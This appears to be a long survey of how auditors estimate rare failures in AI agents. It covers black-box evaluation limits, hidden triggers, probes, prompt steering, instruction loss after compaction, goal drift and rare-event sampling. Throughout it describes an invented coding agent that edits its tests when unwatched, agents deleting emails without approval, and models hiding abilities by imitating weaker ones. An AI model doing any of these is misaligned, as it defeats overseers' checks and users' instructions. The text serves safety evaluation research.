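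*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions by allowing the agent to act at random and to see only part of its surroundings, as long as δ is below 1/2. At δ = 1/2, the agent could toss a coin over every either-or goal and still meet the standard, so an auditor would learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes points out that the extension to hidden states might be false if slowness were penalized, because it gives the agent unlimited time to wander at random after the first step until it succeeds.

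Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that choose deterministically. With the flaky test, the auditor could offer the agent a choice between one pass and a run of failures. At P = 0.3, a perfect agent prefers three failures in a row (34%) to one pass (30%), but prefers one pass to four failures in a row (24%). From those two choices, the auditor can infer that P is between 0.276 and 0.318. With goals of this type, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

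Richens and colleagues note that if an agent acts competently by its own beliefs, the same method that recovers the environment's rules recovers those beliefs, even false ones. The method can therefore be useful even to an auditor who built the environment and already knows its rules. For example, the auditor could estimate how often a coding agent expects reviewers to notice edited tests, which matters for interpreting its good behaviour.

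The method gives only a lower limit on what the agent knows. An agent may know more than its choices reveal because it plans badly, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, or because it is hiding something. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that an agent that can distinguish everything its evaluator can is able to hide any further distinctions it can make. No behavioural test can expose an exact imitation of a weaker model. An auditor who argues from behaviour alone that an agent lacks an ability must therefore assume that the agent is cooperating.

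### Threats that nobody provokes

Suppose a shop threatens a ruinous price war if a competitor opens next door, and no competitor ever does. The shop would behave the same way whether it meant the threat or was bluffing, so watching it for longer would not reveal which.

An agent's record has the same gap. The probability of a trajectory includes the factor π(a | h) only for histories h that occur in it. If no permitted start ever produces h, changing the agent's policy at h would not change the distribution of episodes. The agent's behaviour at h is therefore unidentifiable, and running more episodes doesn't help, as it would if h were merely rare.

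One can find out how the shop would respond to a competitor by opening one. An auditor can find out about many untested behaviours of agents in the same way, by thinking of the right provocation and putting it in the setup. This doesn't work for off-path histories that contain actions the agent itself never takes, such as deleting a test file, because no script can produce those histories.

How an agent would behave in a situation can hurt people even if that situation never arises. The shop's threat keeps competitors away without ever being carried out. Similarly, users who expect an agent to break the build when they revoke its permissions may leave the permissions in place.

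Histories that never arise in an audit can still arise in deployment. For example, when a user switches models halfway through a session, the new model receives a record of actions it might never have taken. The objection holds only for histories that cannot arise in deployment either, and an auditor rarely knows which those are.

### How much testing a rare trigger takes

If a trigger occurs even occasionally, enough episodes will reveal it. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how many episodes are needed and how wrong an auditor can be with fewer.

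In this model, a hidden yes-or-no variable, the trigger, depends on the input. The agent behaves exactly like a safe one unless the trigger is "yes", which happens in a share ε of test episodes and a larger share q of real ones (Srivastava writes δ for q). L is the difference in average harm between triggered and other episodes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The simplest result is the cost of detection. To see at least one trigger with probability 1 − η, it is enough to run

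ln(1/η) / ε

random episodes. For ε = 1/10,000 and a 95% chance, that is about 30,000. Srivastava's theorem calls this number necessary, while the proof shows only that it is sufficient, but the exact minimum here is just two episodes lower. The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every trigger. If the agent misbehaves in only 30% of triggered episodes, as the invented coding agent does after five failures, the auditor needs about 100,000.

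Suppose an auditor runs only 1,000 episodes at the same ε, and that the agent, if unsafe, meets the trigger in half of its real episodes and always misbehaves there. With about 90% probability, the auditor sees exactly what a safe agent would have shown. The true rate of misbehaviour is either 0% or 50%, so whatever figure the auditor reports, the errors in the two cases add up to at least 50 percentage points. Averaged over both cases, the error is at least 25 × 0.9, or about 23 points. Srivastava's general bound for m random episodes is

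(qL/4)(1 − ε)^m

This gives 11 points here because the proof loses a factor of two. Either figure is serious for an auditor who samples ordinary tasks and hopes real use will look similar.

Auditors don't have to sample at random, so Srivastava also considers adaptive ones, who choose each input after seeing the earlier outputs. The proof scatters the triggers over all inputs by a random rule, so that every new input has the same chance ε of being one, however cleverly the auditor chooses. The expected error in the worst case is then at least

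(εL/4)(1 − mε)

This bound is much weaker than it looks because it is proportional to ε. For ε = 1/10,000, it is at most 0.0025 percentage points, too small an error to concern an auditor. As Srivastava notes, this is because evenly scattered triggers are on average as rare in deployment as in testing. The result therefore doesn't show that adaptive auditors miss large risks.

Real triggers are also unlikely to be scattered evenly. Failing five times, for example, is a recognisable situation, and an auditor who suspects that it is a trigger can produce it by setting an impossible task. A search can also exploit such patterns, as Uesato and colleagues' predictor did.

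The adaptive bound also doesn't measure the value of intervening mid-episode. "Adaptive" here means choosing the next query after seeing the last result, which an auditor with start-only access can do by choosing each new episode's starting conditions based on the previous episodes. Mid-episode access would change which inputs the auditor can send, but the bound treats all inputs alike.

### Secret triggers and probes

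Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a large gap between testing and deployment that even an adaptive auditor can't close. The construction uses a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. An input consists of two parts, and the agent misbehaves if applying the function to the second part gives the first. Whoever holds the key can produce these triggers at will, so every deployment episode can contain one. An auditor without the key can't find a trigger in any practical amount of time, provided the auditor also can't compute the function. Otherwise, the auditor could pick any second part and calculate the first.

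The result is broadly correct, but it doesn't need cryptography. A random 128-bit password works just as well against an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs. As with Moore's combination lock, m guesses succeed with probability at most m/2^128, while a user who knows the password succeeds every time. This shows that no feasible amount of black-box testing can rule out a deliberately planted trigger, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces one.

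Srivastava's last result concerns a probe, a detector that reads the model's internals and reports whether the hidden variable is on. Let γ be the probe's rate of correct "yes" reports plus its rate of correct "no" reports, minus 1, so that a perfect probe has γ = 1 and a useless one has γ = 0. According to the theorem, an auditor can estimate the deployment risk to within a margin e, with probability 1 − η, from

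18 ln(12/η) / (γ²e²)

samples each from deployment and from testing. With γ = 0.8, a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, that is about 62,000 of each.

The comparison with black-box testing is unfair because this auditor has samples from deployment and the earlier auditors did not. An auditor with such samples could run the agent on them, score the outputs and take the average. By the standard inequality that Srivastava also uses, 738 samples would give the same accuracy without a probe. A probe would be useful mainly where harm is hard to recognise from the output.

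The proof also contains an error, because its correction for the probe's mistakes leaves out how many samples fall into the "yes" and "no" groups. For example, suppose a probe is right 90% of the time whether or not the trigger is present, the trigger appears in 10% of episodes, and harm occurs in exactly those episodes. The true risk is 10%, but Srivastava's estimate converges to about 1.2% as the auditor collects more samples. The right weights would fix the estimate, but the theorem doesn't hold for the estimator it describes.

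Even a corrected theorem would assume that a good probe exists and that the auditor knows its error rates. Research on model internals has found usable signals for some behaviours, such as the desperation pattern in Claude. But to measure how often a probe detects a trigger, the auditor needs episodes known to contain the trigger, and an auditor who had those would already have found the behaviour.

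## How far prompts steer language models, as measured

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure how much of a real language model's behaviour an auditor can bring about by choosing its starting text. They took a passage of text x_0, placed a prompt of up to k tokens in front of it, and checked which single token the model produced next. Their reachable set contains every output that some prompt of up to k tokens can produce when the model always picks its most likely next token.

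"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b on 5,000 short passages from Wikipedia articles. Prompts of up to ten tokens could make the models produce the article's actual next token at least 97% of the time. When the target was one of the 75 tokens the model already considered most likely, they succeeded at least 85% of the time. When targets were spread evenly from the most likely token to the least likely, they succeeded only 46% of the time on Falcon-7b, although four tokens or fewer were sometimes enough to make one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

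These figures are lower limits, because a failed search doesn't prove that no working prompt exists. For prompts of four tokens or more, Bhargava and colleagues searched using the model's gradients, which requires access to its weights. An auditor with start-only access could use the resulting prompts but couldn't find them this way.

The one-token results also don't tell us whether it is easy or hard to get an agent to edit the tests with a prompt. A coding agent may write thousands of tokens in an episode, and a single prompt has to lead to all of them. Falcon has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so there are 65,536 times as many eleven-token outputs as ten-token prompts. If the model always picks its most likely token, each prompt produces one output, so ten-token prompts can reach at most about one in 65,536 of the eleven-token outputs. But an auditor rarely needs exact wording, and a vast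 number of different outputs would count as editing the tests.

### Dialogue as a control system

Cheng and colleagues measure whole replies instead. In their model, a dialogue begins from an opening text x_0. At each turn the user sends an input u, and the model replies:

x_t = φ(x_(t−1), …, x_0; u_(t−1), …, u_0)

y_t = h(x_t)

Here φ is the language model, and the readout h turns a reply into a measurement such as a formality score or a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". The reachable set from x_0 at turn t contains every measurement that some sequence of inputs can produce. The system is controllable on a set of measurements if the user can reach all of them from every opening.

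Nobody can try every input and every opening, so Cheng and colleagues relax both requirements. They draw inputs at random from a distribution that the experimenter chooses, ignore outcomes with a probability below some threshold p, and sort continuous scores into bins. They define the α-controllable set as the outcomes that a user can reach from at least a share 1 − α of openings. In their example, the user asks for sentences of various lengths after one of four openings. If the user can get each of the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 from three of the four openings, not necessarily the same three, those lengths are in the 0.25-controllable set.

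This suits a developer who wants an instruction to work everywhere, but it is too strict for an auditor looking for failures. An agent that will edit its tests from one opening in five is a problem, but test editing would not be in its 0.1-controllable set, which includes only what is reachable from nearly all openings. The auditor should look at everything reachable from any opening.

### How many runs the guarantees need

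The first theorem gives the number of runs needed to estimate the reachable set from one opening. With N possible outcomes, it asks for

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

independent runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, those runs will include every outcome that has a probability of at least p. The reason is that m runs all miss such an outcome with probability at most (1 − p)^m, so the chance of missing any of the N outcomes is at most N(1 − p)^m.

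For a safe/unsafe verdict, N = 2. With p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives log(0.025) / log(0.99) = 367.04, so the auditor needs 368 runs. If all 368 are safe, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the unsafe outcome has a probability below 1%. As before, about 300 runs would be enough for the unsafe outcome alone, but the theorem requires more because it also accounts for the chance of missing the safe one.

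Cheng and colleagues checked the theorem by repeating one of their estimates 200 times on Gemma3-4B. The formula gave 104 as the required number of runs, but about 40 would have been enough.

The theorem assumes nothing about how the model works, but its guarantee covers only the auditor's own distribution of inputs. Suppose 2% of the tasks an auditor samples are impossible, and the invented coding agent edits its tests on 30% of those. The overall rate is then about 0.6%, below the threshold, and the auditor has roughly a one in ten chance of seeing no test editing in 368 runs. Test editing would count as negligible under the theorem even though the auditor's list includes tasks that often produce it.

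The second theorem concerns the α-controllable set. The experimenter samples k openings, estimates the reachable set from each, and keeps only the outcomes that appear in all of them. The theorem requires

k ≥ log(ε δ_C) / log(1 − α)

With probability at least (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)^k, the outcomes kept by mistake then have a total weight below ε. An outcome's weight is the share of openings that reach it, δ_R is the allowed error for each opening's reachable set, and δ_C is the allowed error from sampling the openings. The bound works because an outcome reachable from less than a 1 − α share of openings has a probability below (1 − α)^k of being reachable from all k sampled openings.

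For α = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence overall, splitting the allowed error evenly gives 64 openings. Each opening then needs about 850 runs at p = 0.01 instead of 368, because all 64 estimates have to be right at once. The total is about 54,000 runs.

However, the proof doesn't account for outcomes that are rarer than p but still common enough to appear in the sample. Suppose the unsafe outcome has a probability of 2% from half of the openings and 0.9% from the other half. At p = 0.01, only half of the openings count as reaching it, so it doesn't belong in the 0.1-controllable set. But 850 runs will almost always include an outcome with a probability of 0.9%, so the procedure would wrongly keep it about 98% of the time.

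### Examples at the start and feedback afterwards

In the main language experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, for a story at a particular level of formality. A separate model scored each reply's formality from 0% to 100%. If the score missed the target, the user's next message gave both numbers and said whether the story was too formal or too informal. In half of the setups, the first request also contained five examples, ranging from "hey man how's it goin" (0%) to "Kind sir, please make your way to the terrace" (100%).

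Without examples, none of the three models was controllable over the full range within five turns, and all leaned towards formal text. With examples and five turns, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the full range, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

For Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, a single turn with five examples worked better than five turns of feedback without examples, while the reverse was true for SmolLM3-3B. The feedback came from a fixed template that an auditor could script before the dialogue began, so the experiment compares two kinds of setup rather than start-only and mid-episode access.

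Feedback didn't make the models settle steadily on the target either. They often overshot it, even though each message gave their distance from it. In one dialogue, Qwen3-4B had to write something 96.31% formal and scored 99.72%. After being told this was too formal, it wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", which scored 99.64%. Two more attempts changed only the last words, and the one after that repeated the sentence exactly.

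Across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the controllable share of the formality range grew with size. But a model that can reach every level of formality may still miss the one requested. Even the largest model missed the requested level by about 25 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for random scores.

Success on one task is also weak evidence of success on another. With examples and feedback, Qwen3-4B covered the full range of formality but only 7% of the range when asked to write sentences with a given average word length. An auditor who finds that a prompt controls an agent's tone shouldn't assume that a similar prompt controls whether it edits tests.

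### Whether the start keeps its hold

These dialogues lasted at most five turns, while an agent may work for hundreds of steps. An instruction that stays in the context may not affect the agent equally at every step.

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, a coding agent. In most sessions, a file that the agent read at the start included an instruction to begin every function with a particular comment. The agent never wrote the comment without that instruction. When it had the instruction, its odds of complying fell by about 5.6% with each further function. At that rate, 90% compliance on the first function would fall to about 79% on the sixteenth. The actual decline was uneven, with much of it in the first three or four functions, and it appeared in only two of the three tasks that involved many functions. McMillan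 noticed the decline during the analysis and had not set out to test for it. Neither the file's length, from 25 to 500 lines, nor the instruction's position within it had a detectable effect.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports a similar decline in a chatbot that leads people through reflection exercises. Early in a session, 82% of replies kept to the prompt's length limit, but only 62% did after the fifteenth turn. Some of the difference could come from the kind of people who have long sessions.

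Some broken instructions were never followed in the first place, so they aren't signs of drift. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), none of five models wrote an essay that obeyed every rule when the prompt contained 80. A model can follow most rules and still get this result, since one that obeyed each rule 95% of the time, independently, would obey all 80 in fewer than 2% of essays. An auditor who sets many starting conditions therefore can't assume that the agent will follow all of them, even at the first step.

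One possible cause of drift is that the prompt becomes a smaller part of the model's context as the text grows. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, gave small models two different prompts followed by the same human-written text, then compared the models' internal states as they processed that text. Because the text was identical, any difference had to come directly from the prompts. Beyond the first layers, the difference shrank roughly as t^(−0.55) to t^(−0.7), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt, so a tenfold increase in t leaves about 20% to 28% of it.

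That is much slower than the exponential forgetting of a simple Markov chain, and it covers only the prompt's direct effect. In a real episode, the prompt also influences what the model writes, and the model keeps reading that text after the direct effect has faded.

Context length may not be the main problem for agents. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that agents succeeded less often as tasks required more steps that depended on one another. Padding the context with extra text also lowered success, but success didn't fall detectably faster as steps were added. The paper measured whether agents completed tasks, however, not whether they followed their original instructions.

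### Goals under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (*Technical Report*, 2025) tested whether agents keep to a goal when other people push against it. The agent managed a simulated investment fund, and its prompt told it either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions. Over 30 simulated quarters, it received news and emails that favoured the other goal. All four models drifted to some degree, although the best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, held almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. Telling the agent that its assigned goal was its "one and only goal" significantly reduced the drift.

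In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted in 30 steps. The researchers then gave them a 30-step history in which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had already drifted, and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further. Others identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it fully.

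Several of the newer models drift when given a transcript, but an auditor who could set only instructions, files and tools would have reported that none do. The transcript came from a single GPT-4o-mini run, so the size of the effect could differ with a transcript from another run.

Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini returned fully to its goal only when the prompt made clear that its budget included the shares it already held.

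Menon and colleagues also let models pursue profits for 15 steps, then rewrote the original prompt to call for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, while the GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. A short record of their own actions can therefore influence some models more than the instruction at the top of the context.

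### When a summary replaces the start

In a long enough episode, the starting prompt may disappear. When the context is nearly full, most agent software uses a process called compaction, in which it asks the model to summarise its work, discards the history and continues from the summary.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tracked how often agents' summaries left out three rules against cheating. The agents had to recreate a program, and the rules, which appeared only in the first message, forbade them to copy the original, use the internet or build on the original's code. On average, about one of the three rules was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth, although the request for a summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Some of that increase may reflect which runs reached a tenth summary,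 since models differ in how often they summarise. They also differ greatly in how many rules they leave out, with GPT-5.3-Codex omitting an average of 2.73 of the three per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51.

In these runs, the cheating began before the first summary, so losing the rules did not start it. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may even have caused the rules to be lost, since an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to write it down.

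Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, provide better evidence that a lost instruction can change behaviour. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. It deleted none in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, when a scripted message told it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. When the researchers repeated the instruction after the same summaries, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell to 13.

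Those 13 sessions suggest that missing instructions are only part of the problem. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that a summary also restates the agent's situation in another voice, which can change how cautious the agent should be. In one of the email sessions, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional emails and spam.

Estimates of how many instructions survive when a transcript is shortened vary widely. Wang and colleagues found that summaries and other shortening methods kept only 17% on average, but they had inserted most of these instructions into long transcripts, many of which were stitched together from separate conversations. Salle and colleagues found that 81% survived in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries in those sessions dropped 6% of requirements about what to build, but 37% of instructions about what to leave alone, such as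 an instruction not to edit the tests.

Agent software can prevent much of this loss. The system in *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original task prompt word for word after every summary. Wang and colleagues used a small model to copy users' constraints into a separate list, which preserved more than 90% of them.

An auditor who controls the setup can vary how and when the software summarises, because both are fixed before the agent's first action. When Salle and colleagues lowered the token limit from 380,000 to 160,000, the GPT models went from at most about two summaries per run to between 15 and 28. An auditor could use a low limit to see how a coding agent behaves after its instruction to leave the tests alone has been summarised several times. If every test episode ends before the first summary, the auditor sees only an agent that still has its original instructions.

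## Searching for failures by choosing where an episode begins

An auditor who suspects what makes an agent fail can often write a start that provokes the failure. Without a suspicion, the auditor has to search the possible starts, and when failures are rare there is little evidence to guide the search. Uesato and colleagues studied this problem in 2018, before language-model agents became common, using two agents that had learned by trial and error in simulators. One drove a racing car and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled the simulated humanoid mentioned earlier and failed if it fell.

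The work is old, but it is still the clearest experiment in which only the starting conditions are set. The researchers chose only x, the shape of the track or the body's initial pose, and did not control the randomness Z.

### Learning from clumsier versions of the agent

A guided search needs an estimate of f(x), the chance of failure from each start. Failures can be too rare to get this estimate by running the agent from many starts and training a predictor on the results. A typical humanoid agent fell only once in 110,000 episodes, and its whole training had taken fewer than 300,000. An auditor who ran that many episodes again would see only two or three falls.

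Uesato and colleagues instead used the agent's training records, because it had fallen much more often while it was learning. Each record included how the episode started, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions, and whether the episode ended in failure. They trained a neural network on these records to predict failure.

Such a predictor can be badly wrong about how often the agent fails and still be useful. Suppose a half-trained agent falls 10% of the time when it starts in one pose and 1% of the time when it starts in another, and the finished agent is a thousand times less likely to fall from either. A predictor that still gives 10% and 1% is wrong by a factor of a thousand, but it correctly identifies which pose is more likely to lead to a fall.

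The researchers drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses and ran one episode from whichever one had the highest predicted chance of failure. They repeated this with new batches until the agent failed. Always using the starting condition with the highest score overall would be riskier, because the predictor might be wrong about it. The table shows the median results for five agents of each type.

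| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, guided starts | 5 | 33 |
| Time, random starts | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time, guided starts, including training the predictor | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

They also tried a simpler method, rerunning the starts that had caused failures in training. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to produce a fall. For one of the five agents it never produced one, because an agent can learn to handle the starts it trained on and still fail from others. An auditor who only replays past incidents could miss failures for the same reason.

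### From one failure to a failure rate

To estimate how often the agent fails in ordinary use, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling, which means picking dangerous starts more often than they ordinarily occur and then counting each failure for less. If the auditor picks a start 50 times as often as it occurs in ordinary use, each failure from it counts as 1/50. The estimate from n episodes is

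(1/n) × Σ [p(x_t) / q(x_t)] × C_t

where p(x) is how often start x ordinarily occurs, q(x) is how often the auditor picks it, and C_t is 1 if episode t ends in failure and 0 otherwise. This is right on average for any q that gives every start that can fail some chance of selection. The choice of q affects only how much the estimate varies from one audit to the next.

It seems natural to pick starts in proportion to p(x)f(x), but if every start can fail, this is no better than picking at random. The variance depends on the average square of the terms in the sum. Since C_t is 0 or 1 and averages f(x) for a given start, that average is

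Σ p(x)² f(x) / q(x)

The variance is smallest when q is proportional to p(x)√f(x). Suppose two starts are equally common, with failure probabilities of 1% and 0.01%. The best sampler picks the first ten times as often as the second, which cuts the variance by about 40% compared with random sampling. If a sampler picked the first a hundred times as often, the second would come up in only about one episode in 100, and each failure there would count as about 50 failures. These rare, large terms would raise the variance back to that of random sampling.

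The auditor draws ordinary starts, keeps each with probability equal to the square root of its predicted f(x), and runs the agent only from those kept. Discarding a start takes almost no compute because no episode runs.

To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three with 95% confidence, the guided method needed 750 episodes in driving, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, the guided method needed 15,000 and random testing 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding one failure, because a search can stop at the first failure, but an estimate has to cover all the ways the agent fails.

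Uesato and colleagues also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. The version picked using the guided method was more than three times as reliable as the one picked using random testing. Taking the last version would not have worked well either, because reliability did not rise steadily during training.

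Importance sampling requires knowing how often each start occurs in ordinary use, but some searches use starts whose ordinary frequency is unknown. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took positions from real games of Go and added two stones that didn't change who was winning. In 58% of the games, they found such a position in which KataGo, a strong Go program, played a losing move. That figure doesn't measure how often KataGo makes such mistakes in ordinary play, where few players would place those stones.

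### Randomness that no choice of start removes

If the outcome depended only on the start, f(x) would always be 0 or 1. An auditor who knew f could then pick only failing starts, and the estimate would have no variance at all. When the agent or its environment behaves randomly, the same start sometimes fails and sometimes doesn't. Even with the best possible q, the variance of a single episode's term is

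(average of √f)² − (average of f)²

with both averages taken over ordinary starts. This is zero only if every start either always fails or never fails.

The auditor's gain therefore depends on how the failures are spread across tasks. The invented coding agent edits its tests in 0.03% of ordinary episodes, and an auditor who samples at random needs about 333,000 episodes to estimate that rate with a standard error of 10% of its value. Suppose all the edits come from one task in 1,000, and the agent edits the tests on 30% of its attempts at those tasks. An auditor who samples only those tasks then needs about 230 episodes. But if the agent has the same 0.03% chance of editing the tests on every task, the auditor still needs about 333,000 episodes, even with perfect knowledge of f.

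### Failures that weaker versions never showed

The method depends on the final agent failing in the same kinds of situation as its earlier versions. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the two sets of failures look nothing alike. This could easily happen with a coding agent. An early version might edit tests because it can't solve hard tasks, while the final version solves them but edits tests when it expects nobody to check. An auditor using a predictor trained on the early records would then focus on hard tasks, where the final agent behaves well.

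The estimate can be badly wrong in such cases even though it is unbiased. Suppose 90% of the final agent's failures come from starts to which the predictor assigns almost no chance of failure. Nearly every audit will miss those starts, and its estimate will be about a tenth of the true rate. On rare occasions an audit will include one, and its estimate will be far too high, so the average over many audits is still right.

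One safeguard is to run random testing alongside the guided method and use the random-testing result if it includes several failures. This takes at most twice as many episodes as random testing alone, but it doesn't help with failures too rare for random testing to find. For the humanoid, the researchers also used a predictor that gives higher failure probabilities to poses unlike any in its training data.

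An outside auditor may not be able to use the method. The auditor only chooses starts when testing the final agent, but the method also requires either the developer's training records or earlier versions of the agent that the auditor can run.

### Saving progress during the episode

Suppose a failure requires five events in a row, each with a 10% chance regardless of where the episode starts. Every start then has f(x) = 0.00001, and an auditor who can only choose the start needs 100,000 episodes on average to see one failure. An auditor who can also restore saved points needs about ten tries per event, or about 50 segments. If each segment is a fifth of an episode, they take about as long to run as ten full episodes.

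Rare-event splitting uses the same idea to estimate the failure rate. The auditor starts many runs, copies those that reach the first event, drops the rest, and continues from the copies. The estimate is the product of the fractions that succeed at each stage. In the example, running 1,000 segments per stage takes as long as running 1,000 full episodes and gives a standard error of about 21%. Random testing would need about 2.2 million episodes to do as well. Because the agent makes every choice itself, splitting avoids the off-path histories that replacing its actions creates.

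These figures are for an auditor who knows the five events and can recognise each one. With Moore's combination lock, whose outputs don't change until it opens, the auditor couldn't tell which runs to copy.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested how much a real signal of progress helps. They gave a small story-writing model an opening that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. At regular intervals, they sorted the unfinished stories into groups, made extra copies in the sparse groups and thinned out the crowded ones. They adjusted each story's weight to keep the estimate unbiased.

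Splitting needed more than five times as many samples as generating whole stories when the stories were grouped at random. When they were grouped by a toxicity score, it still needed over two and a half times as many, probably because the first words of a story that later turns toxic often look harmless. The best versions grouped stories by the model's activations at first and by toxicity later, which roughly halved the number of samples. Even then, the standard deviation of an estimate was larger than the probability being estimated. Splitting loses most of its theoretical advantage without a good measure of progress, and in this experiment the useful measure required access to the model's internals.

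### Opponents that react

An auditor who can intervene during an episode can cause unlucky events instead of waiting for them. In a driving simulator, for instance, the auditor can control the other cars. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that controls the tested system's surroundings, rewarding the policy for bringing the system closer to failure.

*Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2019) explains why a policy can be better than a fixed list of moves. On a small grid, a pursuer that goes three squares up and two to the left traps a fleeing agent in the top left corner. If the agent starts in that corner and the pursuer in the opposite one, the same five moves no longer catch it, but a pursuer that reacts to the agent's position still can. Qin and colleagues limit what opponents may do, because a pursuer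 that could jump straight onto its target would always win without revealing any weakness. They apply the method to driving, with opponents that brake in front of the tested car or merge into its lane.

An auditor with start-only access could install a trained opponent before the episode, like any other script. But the crashes the opponent causes don't show how often the tested car would crash in ordinary traffic. To estimate that, the auditor would also need to know how likely real drivers are to behave like the opponent.

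### Rare prompts for language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) had small models always pick their most likely next token, so the input alone determined whether a model produced a given token. They estimated the probability that a random input would produce it, for tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, using only 65,536 model runs per estimate. Importance sampling worked best, but it had to find inputs that produce the token, and it used the model's gradients to find them.

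*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) uses a method that works with start-only access. It applies splitting to prompts instead of to moments within an episode, and looks for prompts that make a model write at extreme length. The search begins with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest replies. It then alters those slightly to produce more prompts whose replies are at least as long, and repeats the selection.

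For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cut-off rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. In the last set, 33.5% of prompts reached the target of 20,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 0.03%, from 3,700 prompts. Random sampling with the same budget would produce about one such reply on average.

This works because the length of a reply shows how close a prompt came to the target. Uesato and colleagues rejected this kind of method because they had no such measure, since an episode either ended in a fall or didn't. An auditor searching for test editing has the same problem unless they can define what counts as coming close to editing a test. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training, have no natural measure either, so *SCARCE* (2026) proposes learning one from data.

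The prompts in this experiment were also strings of tokens rather than real requests, and the results depended heavily on how the researchers built them. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B reached 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but on 0.93% of those built from another model's. The figures are useful for comparing models on the same prompts, but not for estimating how often users would see the behaviour.

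### Rare replies to a fixed prompt

A single prompt can have a small chance of producing a harmful reply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it generated 10,000 random replies to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. Mild rewording could change a request's probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so knowing that probability for one prompt may reveal little about a similar one.

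An auditor of a language model can also reduce the variance that no choice of start removes. Most of Z is the model's random choice of tokens, and an auditor who can see the token probabilities can apply importance sampling to those choices. Angell and colleagues altered the model's activations to make it less safe, sampled replies from the altered version, and weighted each reply by how likely the original was to write it, relative to the altered version. A reply that the original is a thousand times less likely to write counts as 1/1,000 of a reply. They matched the accuracy of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. This method requires access to the model's internals, but the result describes the original model because the weights correct for the alteration.

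Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, change the model's weights instead. They tested the method on events with independently known probabilities as low as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the training of the altered model. The models were small by current standards, with at most about 2.6 billion parameters.

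Long episodes are harder because small differences between the two models multiply. If the altered model makes each token of a reply 1% more likely, a reply of 1,000 tokens becomes about 21,000 times more likely. Yang and colleagues explain that the altered model can also miss some forms of the behaviour, which usually makes the estimate too low.

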